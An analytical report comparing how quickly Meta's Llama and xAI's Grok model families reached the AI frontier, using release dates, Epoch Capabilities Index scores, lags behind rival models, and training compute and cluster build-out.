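# Release cadence of Meta's Llama and xAI's Grok, and how quickly they caught up with the leading AI models

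## When Meta and xAI entered, and what they released up to July 2025

Llama and Grok are families of large language models, AI systems that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Meta released the first Llama model in February 2023. xAI, which Elon Musk started that year, released the first Grok model in November 2023. OpenAI and Google were ahead of both companies at the time. Within about two years, Meta and xAI each had a model close to the best released by anyone. How quickly they caught up depends on when you start counting and what counts as a release, and people disagree about both.

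*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes two stages in building these models. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which has learned a lot about language and the world but doesn't yet follow instructions. In post-training, developers tune the base model to behave like an assistant and to get better at particular things, such as coding or reasoning. A company can repeat post-training with new data or methods, so several products with different names can share one base model.

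A model's size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, usually given in billions (70B means 70 billion). Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. A release has open weights if anyone can download the trained parameters, though a licence may restrict their use. The frontier is the best capability that any released model has shown by a given date, and release cadence is the time between a company's successive main releases.

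### When the clock starts

Musk incorporated xAI on 9 March 2023 and announced it publicly on 12 July. Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles for investors, gives July as the founding date, while other chronologies give March. On 22 March, when xAI was already incorporated but not yet announced, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing more advanced models. Musk signed it, and Fortune (2023) pointed out that he announced a competitor to ChatGPT just four months later.

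xAI's public announcement in July is probably a better guide than its incorporation to when work on its models began. In *Announcing Grok* (2023), dated 3 November, xAI wrote that it had developed Grok-1 over the previous four months. It had trained a 33-billion-parameter prototype, Grok-0, after the public announcement, and it described the resulting product as "the best we could do with 2 months of training". Grok-1 came 239 days after xAI's incorporation and 114 days after the July announcement.

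How long xAI took to catch up depends on the starting date. If it caught up with Grok 3 in February 2025, it took 23 months from incorporation, 19 from the company's announcement and about 15 and a half from its first model. None of these figures accounts for what the staff already knew about the field. The founding team came largely from Google, DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and university labs.

The same problem is much worse for Meta, whose AI research lab dates from December 2013 and had released large language models before Llama 1. The lab released OPT, a family of language models with up to 175B parameters, in May 2022, and Galactica, a model for scientific text, in November 2022. It took down Galactica's public demo after three days.

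There is still a reasonable case for starting with Llama. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, judged that earlier models built on public data, including OPT, could not compete with the stronger models from Google and DeepMind, and presented Llama as the first that could. The developers were judging their own model, but the claim is a little more believable than most of its kind because Meta had also made OPT. If Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, counts as catching up, Meta took 17 months from Llama 1, almost 27 from OPT, and more than ten years from the opening of its lab. The 17-month figure covers only the Llama models, so it is a poor measure of how long an organisation starting from nothing would need.

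### What counts as a release

A company can announce a model, put it in a consumer product, sell access through an API (an interface that lets other software send text to the model and receive its answers), or publish the weights. These steps can be months apart, and Grok 3's release date depends heavily on which one is counted as the release.

xAI presented Grok 3 in a livestream late on Monday 17 February 2025, as SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025) reported the next day. The company's written announcement, xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), carries the date 19 February. There xAI called the model an "early preview", offered it to paying subscribers of the social network X and promised API access "in the coming weeks". In SpaceXSI's *Release Notes*, the developer log of the company that was then xAI, the API launch falls on 3 April. Epoch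 AI's *Grok 3*, an entry in that research group's database of models, has 9 April as the release date.

The earliest and latest dates are 51 days apart, so using Epoch's date instead of the livestream's puts Grok 3 seven weeks further behind its rivals. The six-day difference between the API dates matters less, and the company's own log seems the better authority on when it opened its service.

The argument for dating Grok 3 from its April API release is that outside testers generally need an API to run a model through hundreds of benchmark questions, so until then most of the evidence about Grok 3 came from xAI. xAI also said in its February announcement that the model was "still in training", so the version developers got in April may have differed from the one subscribers tried in February. But the April date has a problem too, because subscribers were already using a Grok 3 model in February.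 Some people had used an early version even before that without knowing it, because xAI had entered it under the codename "chocolate" in Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare anonymous models.

The choice of date also changes the intervals between releases. xAI's *Grok-2 Beta Release* (2024) announced Grok 2 on 13 August 2024 and promised it to developers later that month. According to the developer log, the API's public beta opened on 4 November, and the first API model with Grok 2 in its name arrived on 14 December. By API dates, Grok 3 came 110 days after Grok 2, and Grok 4 came 97 days after Grok 3. The gaps between announcements were 188 and 142 days. xAI looks much quicker by API dates, mainly because its API started late and then caught up with its announcements. The two dates coincided by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4 to subscribers and developers on the same day (*Grok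 4*, 2025).

Meta announced Llama 1 on 24 February 2023 and sent the weights to researchers who applied, approving them case by case. *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), a survey of language models, records that the licence covered only research and ruled out commercial use. Llama 1 was therefore not strictly an open-weights release when it came out. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. The leak made Llama 1 open-weights in practice because anyone could then download it, although Meta had not given most of those people permission to use it.

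Meta made Llama 2 open from the start. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, announced the models for both research and commercial use, under a licence Meta had written itself. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which could affect only a handful of very large competitors. Later Llama models came under updated versions of this licence. xAI also published the weights of Grok 1, on 17 March 2024, 135 days after the first users got access. According to Real Python, a site for programmers, it used Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no such limit on large companies.

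### The main releases

Each date below is the day a company announced a model and gave at least some outsiders access to it, either immediately or within days. Meta began distributing each Llama model's weights on that day. xAI usually opened each Grok model to subscribers on that day, but it first offered Grok 1 through a waiting list to a limited number of users in the United States.

| Release | Date | Largest size released | Form of access | Days since previous |
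|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 24 February 2023 | 65B | Weights for approved researchers | – |
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | 70B | Open weights | 144 |
| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | 70B | Open weights | 275 |
| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | 405B | Open weights | 96 |
| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | 400B | Open weights | 256 |
| Grok 1 | 3 November 2023 | 314B | Waiting list; open weights in March 2024 | – |
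| Grok 2 | 13 August 2024 | Undisclosed at launch | X subscribers; API later | 284 |
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | Undisclosed at launch | X subscribers; API in April | 188 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Undisclosed at launch | Subscribers and API | 142 |

The sizes can't be compared directly because Llama 4 and Grok 1 are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for any given piece of text. Grok 1 has eight of these parts, called experts, and uses two at a time, whereas the 405B Llama model uses all of its parameters every time. Meta also previewed a far larger Llama 4 model, Behemoth, in April 2025. It isn't in the table because it was still training and Meta did not release it that day.

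Grok's intervals shrink at each step, while Llama's go up and down with no obvious trend. Meta's average depends heavily on how one treats Llama 3.1. If it counts as a separate release, Meta averaged 193 days over the four intervals in the table, close to xAI's 205 over three. But one could fairly treat Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 as a single generation released in two parts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does something similar, calling its models "Llama 3" for short although every result is for a 3.1 model. On that count Meta averaged 257 days and xAI was clearly faster. With only three or four intervals per company, neither average is very reliable.

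The table leaves out the intermediate releases. xAI announced Grok 1.5 on 28 March 2024, between Grok 1 and Grok 2. Meta released Llama 3.2 on 25 September 2024 and Llama 3.3 on 6 December 2024. Including these reduces the average gap between releases to about 129 days for Llama and 154 for Grok, which puts Meta ahead again. The ranking seems to depend on which releases are counted.

The time between releases also differs from the time it took to make a model. Llama 2 was trained from January to July 2023, according to Touvron and colleagues, so Meta had begun work on it before releasing Llama 1. They put the pretraining run for the largest Llama 1 model at about 21 days, compared with the 144 days between the first two releases. Some of the remaining time went on work that doesn't change a model's size, such as testing for harmful behaviour. Meta also trained a 34B version of Llama 2, but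 Touvron and colleagues explained that it was held back because there had not been time to test it enough for such behaviour.

### Version numbers and base models

Companies choose version numbers for marketing and can give a new one to an old base model. In its list of models with very large training compute, Epoch AI therefore counts each base model once and ignores the releases built on it. For example, all variants of Llama 3.1 405B share one entry.

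This rule excludes Llama 3.2 and 3.3 because both were built from existing models, but it removes no rows from the Llama half of the table. The larger Llama 3.2 models could interpret images because Meta had attached an image-reading component to a Llama 3.1 text model. The Llama Team had described this method in July, explaining that it trained the new component and left the language model's parameters unchanged. Llama 3.3 was a 70B model whose gains Meta attributed to better post-training. Llama 3.1 405B stays on the list, despite being numbered as a point release, because it had its own pretraining run.

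Grok is harder to assess because xAI has disclosed so little. Many observers believe that Grok 4 uses the same base model as Grok 3 with much more reinforcement learning (RL), a form of post-training in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. xAI's announcement of Grok 4 is consistent with this. The company credited Grok 3 with a leap in pretraining and described the work on Grok 4 as reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". It mentioned no new pretraining run, but it also didn't say that Grok 4 used Grok 3's base model. At the launch, an xAI researcher named Wu said that between the two models the company was putting "a lot of compute into reasoning and RL", as quoted by R&D World.

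Some circumstantial evidence also suggests that Grok 3 and Grok 4 share a base model. Glama's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which appears to reproduce xAI's developer documentation, gives November 2024 as the end of both models' training data. Oracle's *xAI Grok 4 (Deprecated)*, written for its cloud customers, gives the same month for Grok 4. If xAI had pretrained a new base model in the spring of 2025, it would probably have used newer data, though it could have reused an old dataset. Musk later told investors that the planned Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, which IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reported as double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4. Models with a shared base would be expected to be the same size.

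*Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, a launch report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives Grok 4 1.7 trillion parameters, while Musk's comparison implies 3 trillion. The larger figure deserves more weight because Musk was in a position to know and the report itself lists the model's architectural details as undisclosed. Still, xAI had published no model card, the technical summary that normally accompanies a release, and Epoch AI called the company's public statements about Grok 4's training "often vague". A shared base model looks likely, perhaps very likely, but xAI has not confirmed it.

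If it is right, xAI released three base models up to July 2025, not the four that the names suggest. The average interval between them would rise from 205 days to 236, compared with 193 for Llama counted the same way. Grok 4, which followed Grok 3 after 142 days, the shortest gap in the series, would be an upgrade to a model that xAI already had. Such an upgrade can still make a large difference to users, because reinforcement learning had become a major source of new capability by 2025.

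## How close each release came to the best model of its day

"Near the frontier" can refer to a model's rank, score gap, or lag. Rank is its place at release among all the models out by that day. Score gap is the number of points between it and the best of those models. Lag is the time since another company first released a model at least as good. A model can be close to the frontier by one measure and far from it by another. When Meta released Llama 3 70B in April 2024, a better model had been available for 13 months, but Llama was only about 5 points behind the leading model because the leaders had barely improved in that time.

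All three require a scale that covers both 2023 and 2025. A single benchmark works poorly for this because a test that suited 2023 models is usually too easy for 2025 models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks.

### How the index works

Epoch AI gives every AI model a capability, C. Every benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which sets how sharply scores climb as capability passes that difficulty. The expected score on a benchmark then follows an S-shaped curve:

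expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Models far above that level all score close to 100%, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the available results, so nobody has to decide by hand which tests are hard. This also lets Epoch compare two models that share no benchmarks, as long as other models' results connect the benchmarks they took.

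The raw capabilities have no natural unit, so Epoch scales them to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score.

Developers can inflate their models' scores on the index, as on other benchmarks, by choosing flattering results to publish or by tuning models to well-known benchmarks. Epoch tries to offset selective publication with its own tests and independent leaderboards. It sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models tune more aggressively, and if so, the scores probably overstate Llama's abilities more than Grok's.

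Scores also change slightly whenever Epoch adds data and refits its statistical model. Llama 3.1 405B has a score of 128.99 in the August 2026 edition but 128 on its model page in December. GPT-4o's August score of 128.78 falls between the two, so mixing editions can create or remove a lag. The lags below all come from the August edition.

### From scores to lags

A model's lag is the number of days between its release and the earliest rival release with an equal or higher score. Its score gap is the difference between its score and that of the best model available on the day it was released. Epoch AI publishes the scores and dates but not the lags, which are calculated by subtracting the dates in its table. Llama and Grok models are dated by their announcements, except that Epoch scored only the December 2024 version of Grok 2.

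| Release | ECI | Points behind the leader | First rival at least as good | Lag (days) | Lag if the score is at either end of its interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 113.21 | 12.6 | GPT-4 (125.82) | At least 126 | At least 126 |
| Llama 3 70B | 122.47 | 5.1 | GPT-4 (125.82) | 401 | 49 to 401 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 128.99 | 1.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.00) | 33 | 0 to 145 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 133.04 | 11.9 | o1-preview (135.85) | 205 | 109 to 205 |
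| Grok 2 (December) | 130.76 | 5.8 | o1-preview (135.85) | 91 | 91 to 213 |
| Grok 3 | 139.06 | 3.7 | o1 (142.74) | 62 | 0 to 62 |
| Grok 4 | 147.10 | 0.9 | o3 (147.10) | 84 | 0 to 106 |

Llama 1 isn't in the table because the public index has no scores for models from before 2023, which were its main rivals. For the same reason, Llama 2's actual lag may be longer than the one given. Grok 1 has no score.

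Meta's lag fell from 401 days to 33 in the three months between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, but the 401-day figure depends heavily on the score of the original GPT-4, from March 2023. OpenAI's June 2023 update of GPT-4 scores 121.73, slightly below Llama 3 70B. If the March version had scored the same, the first better rival in the table would be Claude 3 Opus, and the lag would be 49 days. GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023, might well have been an earlier better rival, but it has no score in this edition. The score gap fell less sharply, from 5.1 points to 1.0.

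GPT-4 led the index for 352 days. No later model has led for as long as 100 days, and the typical leader since then has lasted about seven weeks. By this measure, a company that just failed to match GPT-4 in early 2024 was therefore a year behind, while one that just failed to match the leader a year later might be only weeks behind.

Llama 4 Maverick, the 400B model that Meta released in April 2025, was a clear step back. It came out 205 days after o1-preview, a better model, perhaps partly because o1-preview was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and Maverick was not. But reasoning models account for only about 40 days of that lag. The first non-reasoning model to beat Maverick was the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 134.34 and came out 165 days before Maverick.

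Grok 3 also does much better in this comparison, because the version that Epoch scored was not a reasoning model and no other non-reasoning model in the table had reached 139 by then. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released ten days after xAI's livestream, scores 137.60. By this standard xAI had no lag in February 2025, since it trailed only reasoning models.

Grok 3's 62-day lag depends on a slightly unfair choice of dates, though. It runs from 17 December 2024, when developers got o1, to the day xAI presented Grok 3 to subscribers. ChatGPT users had o1 from 5 December, so the lag between the two consumer launches is 74 days. The lag between the two API launches is 113 days, using Epoch's date of 9 April for Grok 3.

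### Ranks at release

Epoch AI's model pages give each model's rank on its release day. *Llama 3.1-405B* ranks that model second of 67, behind only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and *Grok-2 (Dec 2024)* ranks the December version of Grok 2 fourth of 85. Epoch AI ranked Grok 3 sixth of 102, and its *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks Meta's model 15th of 101. The standard version of Maverick ranked lower on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), at 32nd on 12 April 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

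Grok 3 again ranks lower because it is dated by its API release. Two of the five models ahead of it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came out after xAI's livestream on 17 February, when it would have ranked fourth. By the August scores, Grok 4 tied with o3 for second place in July 2025, behind OpenAI's o3-pro (148.04). Neither Meta nor xAI had topped the index by then.

Rank is the crudest of the three measures because it counts models rather than companies. In the August table, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have five models ahead of Maverick, many of them variants of one another. Meta would have ranked higher if the table had listed only each company's best model, but it would have been just as far behind the leader.

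A composite score also hides large differences between skills. Maverick and Grok 3 scored almost the same on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions (67% and 68%), but on the programming exercises in Aider Polyglot, Maverick scored 16% and Grok 3 scored 53%. Llama 3.1 405B's results were also uneven, though less so. It was within three points of both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on hard mathematics and on GPQA Diamond, but solved 8% of the hacking challenges in Cybench, compared with Claude's 18%.

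### How much to trust the lags

Epoch's confidence interval for Llama 3.1 405B's score runs from 126.57 to 132.94. A score at the top of that range would put it ahead of every earlier model, while one at the bottom would put it 145 days behind Claude 3 Opus, the first model to beat that score. So although its estimated lag is one month, the data are consistent with anything from no lag to more than four months.

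The last column of the table repeats this exercise for the other models. It unrealistically holds every rival's score fixed, so the ranges are rough. Llama 3.1 405B, Grok 3 and Grok 4 could each have been level with the frontier, so the differences between their lags mean very little. Maverick's result is firmer, because even at the top of its interval it would have been 109 days behind.

Grok 4's lag is especially sensitive to small differences in score because Grok 4 and o3 have the same score to two decimal places. If o3 had scored a hundredth of a point lower, o3-pro would have been the first model to match Grok 4, and the lag would drop from 84 days to 29. This sensitivity also explains why xAI's lag appears to grow in the table between Grok 3 and Grok 4, even though its score gap shrinks from 3.7 points to 0.9 and its rank improves. xAI seems much more likely to have been catching up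 over those months than falling back.

### Measuring against a trend line

Another method compares a model with a straight line fitted through the leaders' scores. The lag is the time since the line reached the model's score, even if no company had released a model with that score by then. April 2024 is a natural starting point for the line because Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% that month.

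A line starting in April 2024 rises about 15 points a year. Measured against that line up to February 2026, Meta was 5.0 to 19.5 months behind and xAI was 1.0 to 11.5 months behind. These lags look far worse than those in the table, especially for Meta.

Much of the difference comes from when each lag is measured. The trend-line method tracks a company's lag continuously, so the lag grows by a month for every month without a new model. Meta's high of 19.5 months is for February 2026, ten months after Llama 4, and xAI's high of 11.5 months is for April 2025, shortly before Grok 3's release by Epoch's dating. The lags in the table are measured only on release day, so they are best compared with the low ends of the trend-line ranges, which are 5.0 months for Meta (July 2024) and 1.0 month for xAI (July 2025).

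Measuring a model against a trend line can give a different lag than measuring it against competing models, because real models don't sit on the line. A later fit by Epoch AI, using scores from September 2026, has one line rising 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and another rising 14 points a year for the leading models since September 2024. Llama 3.1 405B scores 128.97 in that edition, a level the first line reached in mid-February 2024, about five months before Meta released the model. But the best model available in mid-February was still GPT-4, which scored nearly three points lower. Measured against competitors' models, Meta was about one month behind.

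For Grok 4, by contrast, the trend line understates the lag. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, a month before the line reached o3's level. Grok 4 was therefore about 53 days behind the trend but 84 days behind o3.

No single score can swing a comparison with the trend line, whereas o3's score swings Grok 4's result in the comparison with actual releases. But a company can be behind the line without being behind any other company. OpenAI itself was as much as 5.7 months behind the line in September 2024, which makes Meta's best figure of 5.0 months look fairly ordinary. Comparing a newcomer with actual releases seems the better way to judge how quickly it matched its rivals, though the intervals are wide.

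### The disagreement over Grok 4

Of the Llama and Grok models released up to July 2025, Grok 4 has the strongest claim to have been the best in the world on release. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, gave it 73 on its composite index. Notebookcheck reported that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had 70, an updated DeepSeek R1 had 68 and Claude Opus 4 had 64. On the ECI, however, Grok 4 only ties with o3.

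The two indexes agree more than they seem to. The ECI also puts Grok 4 and o3 slightly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (146.17), with Claude and DeepSeek further behind. The indexes use different benchmarks, so a three-point lead on one can easily be a tie on the other. Epoch's intervals for Grok 4 (144.69 to 153.68) and o3 (144.35 to 152.96) overlap almost completely, so the ECI doesn't rule out a small lead for Grok 4. The comparison with o3-pro is also unsettled, because the launch scores that Notebookcheck quoted don't include it.

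Some of the evidence from individual tests was strong. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles that require working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Grok 4 scored 15.9%, about twice the previous best of roughly 8%. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reported that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had checked the result on data that xAI couldn't see.

xAI's figures for Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 difficult academic questions, deserve more caution. The company reported 25.4% for Grok 4 alone, 38.6% with tools such as web search, and 44.4% for Grok 4 Heavy, a version that runs several AI agents on the same problem. With tools, Gemini had 26.9% and o3 had 24.9%. But the Grok numbers came from xAI's own testing and had not yet appeared on the exam's public leaderboard. The highest of them also belongs to a different product, which cost $300 a month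 against $30 for the ordinary version and has no ECI score.

Users were less impressed with Grok 4 than the benchmarks would suggest. Scientific American described reports that it made simple coding mistakes more often than Claude or Gemini, though other users thought it just had different strengths. Alex Olteanu, an editor at the education platform DataCamp, found it strong at mathematics and programming but expected trouble with large codebases, and it did poorly when he asked it to analyse a 170-page PDF. A few users' impressions are weaker evidence than dozens of benchmarks, but they concern long, messy tasks that many benchmarks leave out. xAI had probably caught up with the leaders on difficult, self-contained problems, but it is much less clear whether it had done so in everyday work.

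### From entry to the frontier

The time each company took to catch up depends on which of these standards is used. The table counts Meta's time from the release of Llama 1 and xAI's from its incorporation in March 2023.

| Standard | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| First on the ECI at release | Not by July 2025 | Not by July 2025 |
| Second on the ECI, or tied for second | 17 months (Llama 3.1 405B) | 28 months (Grok 4) |
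| About one point or less behind the leader | 17 months (Llama 3.1 405B) | 28 months (Grok 4) |
| Lag of less than three months | 17 months (Llama 3.1 405B) | 23 months (Grok 3) |

Meta's catch-up time is the same under every standard it met, because Llama 3.1 405B did well on all of them and no other Llama came close. xAI's catch-up time depends more on how it is measured. The December version of Grok 2 missed the three-month limit by one day, so a limit of 100 days would cut xAI's time to 21 months. Dating Grok 3 from its API launch would instead put its lag at 113 days, and xAI would not have caught up until Grok 4, at 28 months.

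These starting points favour Meta, because its time is counted from a finished model. Counting from Grok 1 instead shortens xAI's time to about 15 and a half months if Grok 3 is taken as the model that caught up, or 20 months if Grok 4 is. On that basis the two companies took roughly the same time, and the evidence isn't good enough to say which was faster.

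## How much of the speed came from computing clusters

SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, attributes much of Grok's progress to computing power. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing, the company says compute is "directly correlated with the quality of intelligence" on complex reasoning tasks. It also says Grok reached frontier-level scientific reasoning within two years of its first release, sooner than other leading developers had reported.

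Clusters explain how quickly xAI caught up only if xAI built them unusually fast, used them for much larger training runs, and got better models sooner than it would have with smaller runs. xAI did build the clusters quickly, and its runs were very large, but it is much less clear that the runs needed to be that large. Clusters explain Meta's results poorly, because Meta had similar hardware by the end of 2024 and then fell further behind.

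### How fast xAI built Colossus

Colossus, now usually called Colossus 1, is xAI's data centre in a former Electrolux building in Memphis, Tennessee. It houses GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI training. In September 2024, Musk posted that his team had brought 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs online that weekend, 122 days after starting (quoted in Converge Digest's *xAI activates Project Colossus in Memphis with 100k H100 GPUs*). xAI says on its web page *Our gigafactory of compute* that it had been told to expect the work to take 24 months.

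The 122-day figure looks about right. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) dates the first construction work, a new road, to 24 April 2024 and the full 100,000 GPUs to 2 September, 131 days later. Epoch uses company statements as well as satellite images, so this isn't a fully independent check. Musk's claim on 22 July that training had begun with 100,000 GPUs fits less well, because Epoch puts only 25,000 at the site three weeks later. xAI had probably started training on part of the cluster. According to Nvidia, as cited in Lockwood's reference notes on supercomputers, training began 19 days after the first rack of equipment arrived.

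xAI also says it doubled the cluster in another 92 days, which would mean early December 2024. Epoch dates the 200,000th GPU to 17 February 2025, 168 days after the first 100,000 were ready. xAI's own timeline gives 276 days from groundbreaking to 200,000 GPUs, leaving 154 for the doubling. The 92 days may run from the start of work on the second half, but xAI doesn't explain this. Even on Epoch's dates, though, xAI went from an empty building to 200,000 GPUs in under ten months. The computing equipment could then draw 278 megawatts, and 340 after xAI added 30,000 newer Blackwell GPUs in July 2025.

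By Epoch AI's count, Colossus was the largest AI data centre in the world from September 2024 until June 2025, when an Amazon site built for Anthropic overtook it. Other companies had sites of comparable size, however. A Google site in Nebraska already had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024, and Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s late that year, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). xAI stood out because it reached this size so soon after having no data centre at all.

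### What xAI and Meta trained

The time a training run takes depends on its total arithmetic, the number of GPUs and how fast each GPU actually works:

training time = training compute / (number of GPUs × operations per second per GPU)

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). An H100 in a large, well-run cluster performs about 400 trillion per second, roughly 40% of its theoretical maximum at the precision developers commonly use. The table applies this speed to a cluster of 16,384 GPUs, the size Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and to the first 100,000 GPUs at Colossus. The compute estimates come from Epoch AI, which gives confidence labels only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the two models with the least compute have none.

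| Model | Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Confidence | Days on 16,384 GPUs | Days on 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.81 | – | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38 | High-precision | 67 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.2 | – | 4 | 0.6 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (unreleased) | 52 | High-precision, preliminary | 92 | 15 |
| Grok 2 | 30 | High-precision | 53 | 9 |
| Grok 3 | 350 to 460 | High-precision | 618 to 812 | 101 to 133 |
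| Grok 4 | 500 | Speculative | 883 | 145 |

The estimate for Grok 3 is a range because Epoch has published two figures. The higher one is in its list of very large models. The lower one comes from another edition of its data and roughly matches the rounded value on *Power & grid demand*, a site that republishes Epoch's database. The 30% gap is large for an estimate labelled high-precision, but it makes little difference here because both figures are more than ten times the estimate for Grok 2.

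The calculated times are slightly too short. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 405B reports 30.84 million GPU-hours, which is 78 days on 16,384 GPUs rather than the calculated 67. Grok 4's time is especially uncertain because much of its training was probably reinforcement learning, which uses GPUs less efficiently than pretraining. If Grok 4 shares Grok 3's base model, its total also includes most of the training already done for Grok 3.

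Without its Colossus cluster, xAI could not have released Grok 3 when it did, at least not in the same form. It had rented 20,000 H100s from Oracle to train Grok 2. A run of Grok 3's size would have taken at least 506 days on those GPUs, so if it had started in early September 2024, it would have finished in January 2026 at the earliest. On Colossus's 100,000 GPUs, the same run would have finished between mid-December and mid-January, in time for the launch on 17 February 2025.

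But Colossus can't explain how close xAI already was before Grok 3. Grok 2 came out in August 2024, before the cluster was complete, and its December version followed the first better rival model by only 91 days. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, its best result, on a cluster a sixth the size of Colossus.

Meta's training runs grew little after that. It trained Behemoth on 32,000 GPUs, using about a third more compute than for Llama 3.1 405B. Maverick, the largest released Llama 4 model, took far less compute because it activates only 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters at a time. Epoch doubts that Meta ever used its whole 100,000-GPU cluster for a single full training run. Meta's case therefore shows that a company can own a huge cluster without training a huge model, but it gives little evidence of what would have happened if Meta had trained one.

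xAI's total supply of compute was also unremarkable. In its documentation on chip users, Epoch estimates how much compute each leading developer had for research, training and serving its users. It counts in H100-equivalents, so a newer chip that does 2.5 times the work of an H100 counts as 2.5.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,580,000 |
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,740,000 |
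| Meta's AI division | 248,000 | 996,000 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 |
| xAI | 203,000 | 635,000 |

These are medians with wide ranges, especially for Google and Meta, which use much of their hardware for advertising and recommendations. Meta's figure for 2024 could be from 124,000 to 480,000. Still, when xAI was training Grok 3, it probably had about half as much compute as OpenAI and about the same as Anthropic. xAI seems to have differed mainly in how it used its compute. It had most of its GPUs at one site and fewer customers to serve than OpenAI, so it could put around half of its compute into a single run.

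### What the extra compute bought

Some models trained with much less compute reached Grok 3's level before it did, which suggests that larger training runs were not the reason for xAI's speed. The table compares Grok 3 with three rivals, using Epoch's compute estimates and the ECI, its combined benchmark score.

| Model | Release | Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 3.5 | 139.71 |
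| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 350 to 460 | 139.06 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 34 | 141.83 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 66 | 150.00 |

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model that matched Grok 3 four weeks before Grok 3 came out, using about a hundredth of the compute. At the speed used above, its training run would have taken about six days on the cluster that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. A week after Grok 3, Anthropic released a Claude model that did slightly better with perhaps a tenth of Grok 3's compute. Epoch's estimate for Claude is rough because it is based on Anthropic's comments about cost, but even the top of the range (100) is less than a third of the lower estimate for Grok 3.

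The compute explanation is perhaps hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's GPT-5. In the 101 days that Colossus would have needed to train Grok 3, xAI's 20,000 rented GPUs could have done about 70 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, slightly more than Epoch's estimate for GPT-5. So if xAI had known in 2024 what OpenAI knew in 2025, it might have been able to train a much better model than Grok 3 without Colossus.

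However, the comparison is partly unfair to Grok 3 because the version Epoch scored was not a reasoning model, whereas DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 are, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet can be used as one. Reasoning raises scores a lot with relatively little extra training. Grok 3 led non-reasoning models at its launch, which suggests that the extra pretraining did improve the model.

Grok's score rose by 8.3 points in the 188 days between the announcements of Grok 2 and Grok 3. Epoch's trend line for non-reasoning models rises about 6 points a year, or about 3 points over the same period. The other 5 points equal about ten months of progress at that rate. They are a rough estimate of what compute contributed, and probably an upper limit, since xAI started well behind the leaders and must have improved its methods as well.

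GPT-4.5, OpenAI's non-reasoning model from the same month, is the obvious comparison. It scored about a point and a half lower than Grok 3, but its training compute is very uncertain. Epoch's list of large models gives 64 × 10²⁴ FLOP, labelled as low-precision, while the republished database gives about 400 × 10²⁴. If the higher figure is right, the two companies got similar results from similar amounts of pretraining compute, but if the lower one is right, OpenAI nearly matched Grok 3 with less than a fifth of the compute.

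Grok 4 gained another 8 points over Grok 3, about as much as Grok 3 had gained over Grok 2. Total training compute rose by less than half from Grok 3 to Grok 4, compared with more than tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3. This suggests that Grok 4's gain came more from reinforcement learning than from sheer size, although the added compute could still have been 150 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the total used to train Grok 2. A company without a large cluster would have struggled to add that much in the 142 days between the Grok 3 and Grok 4 launches.

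Meta's results also fit poorly with a simple link between compute and quality. Maverick scored 4 points higher than Llama 3.1 405B with about a seventeenth of the training compute. However, Meta trained Maverick partly on Behemoth's outputs, so some of Behemoth's compute arguably belongs in Maverick's total.
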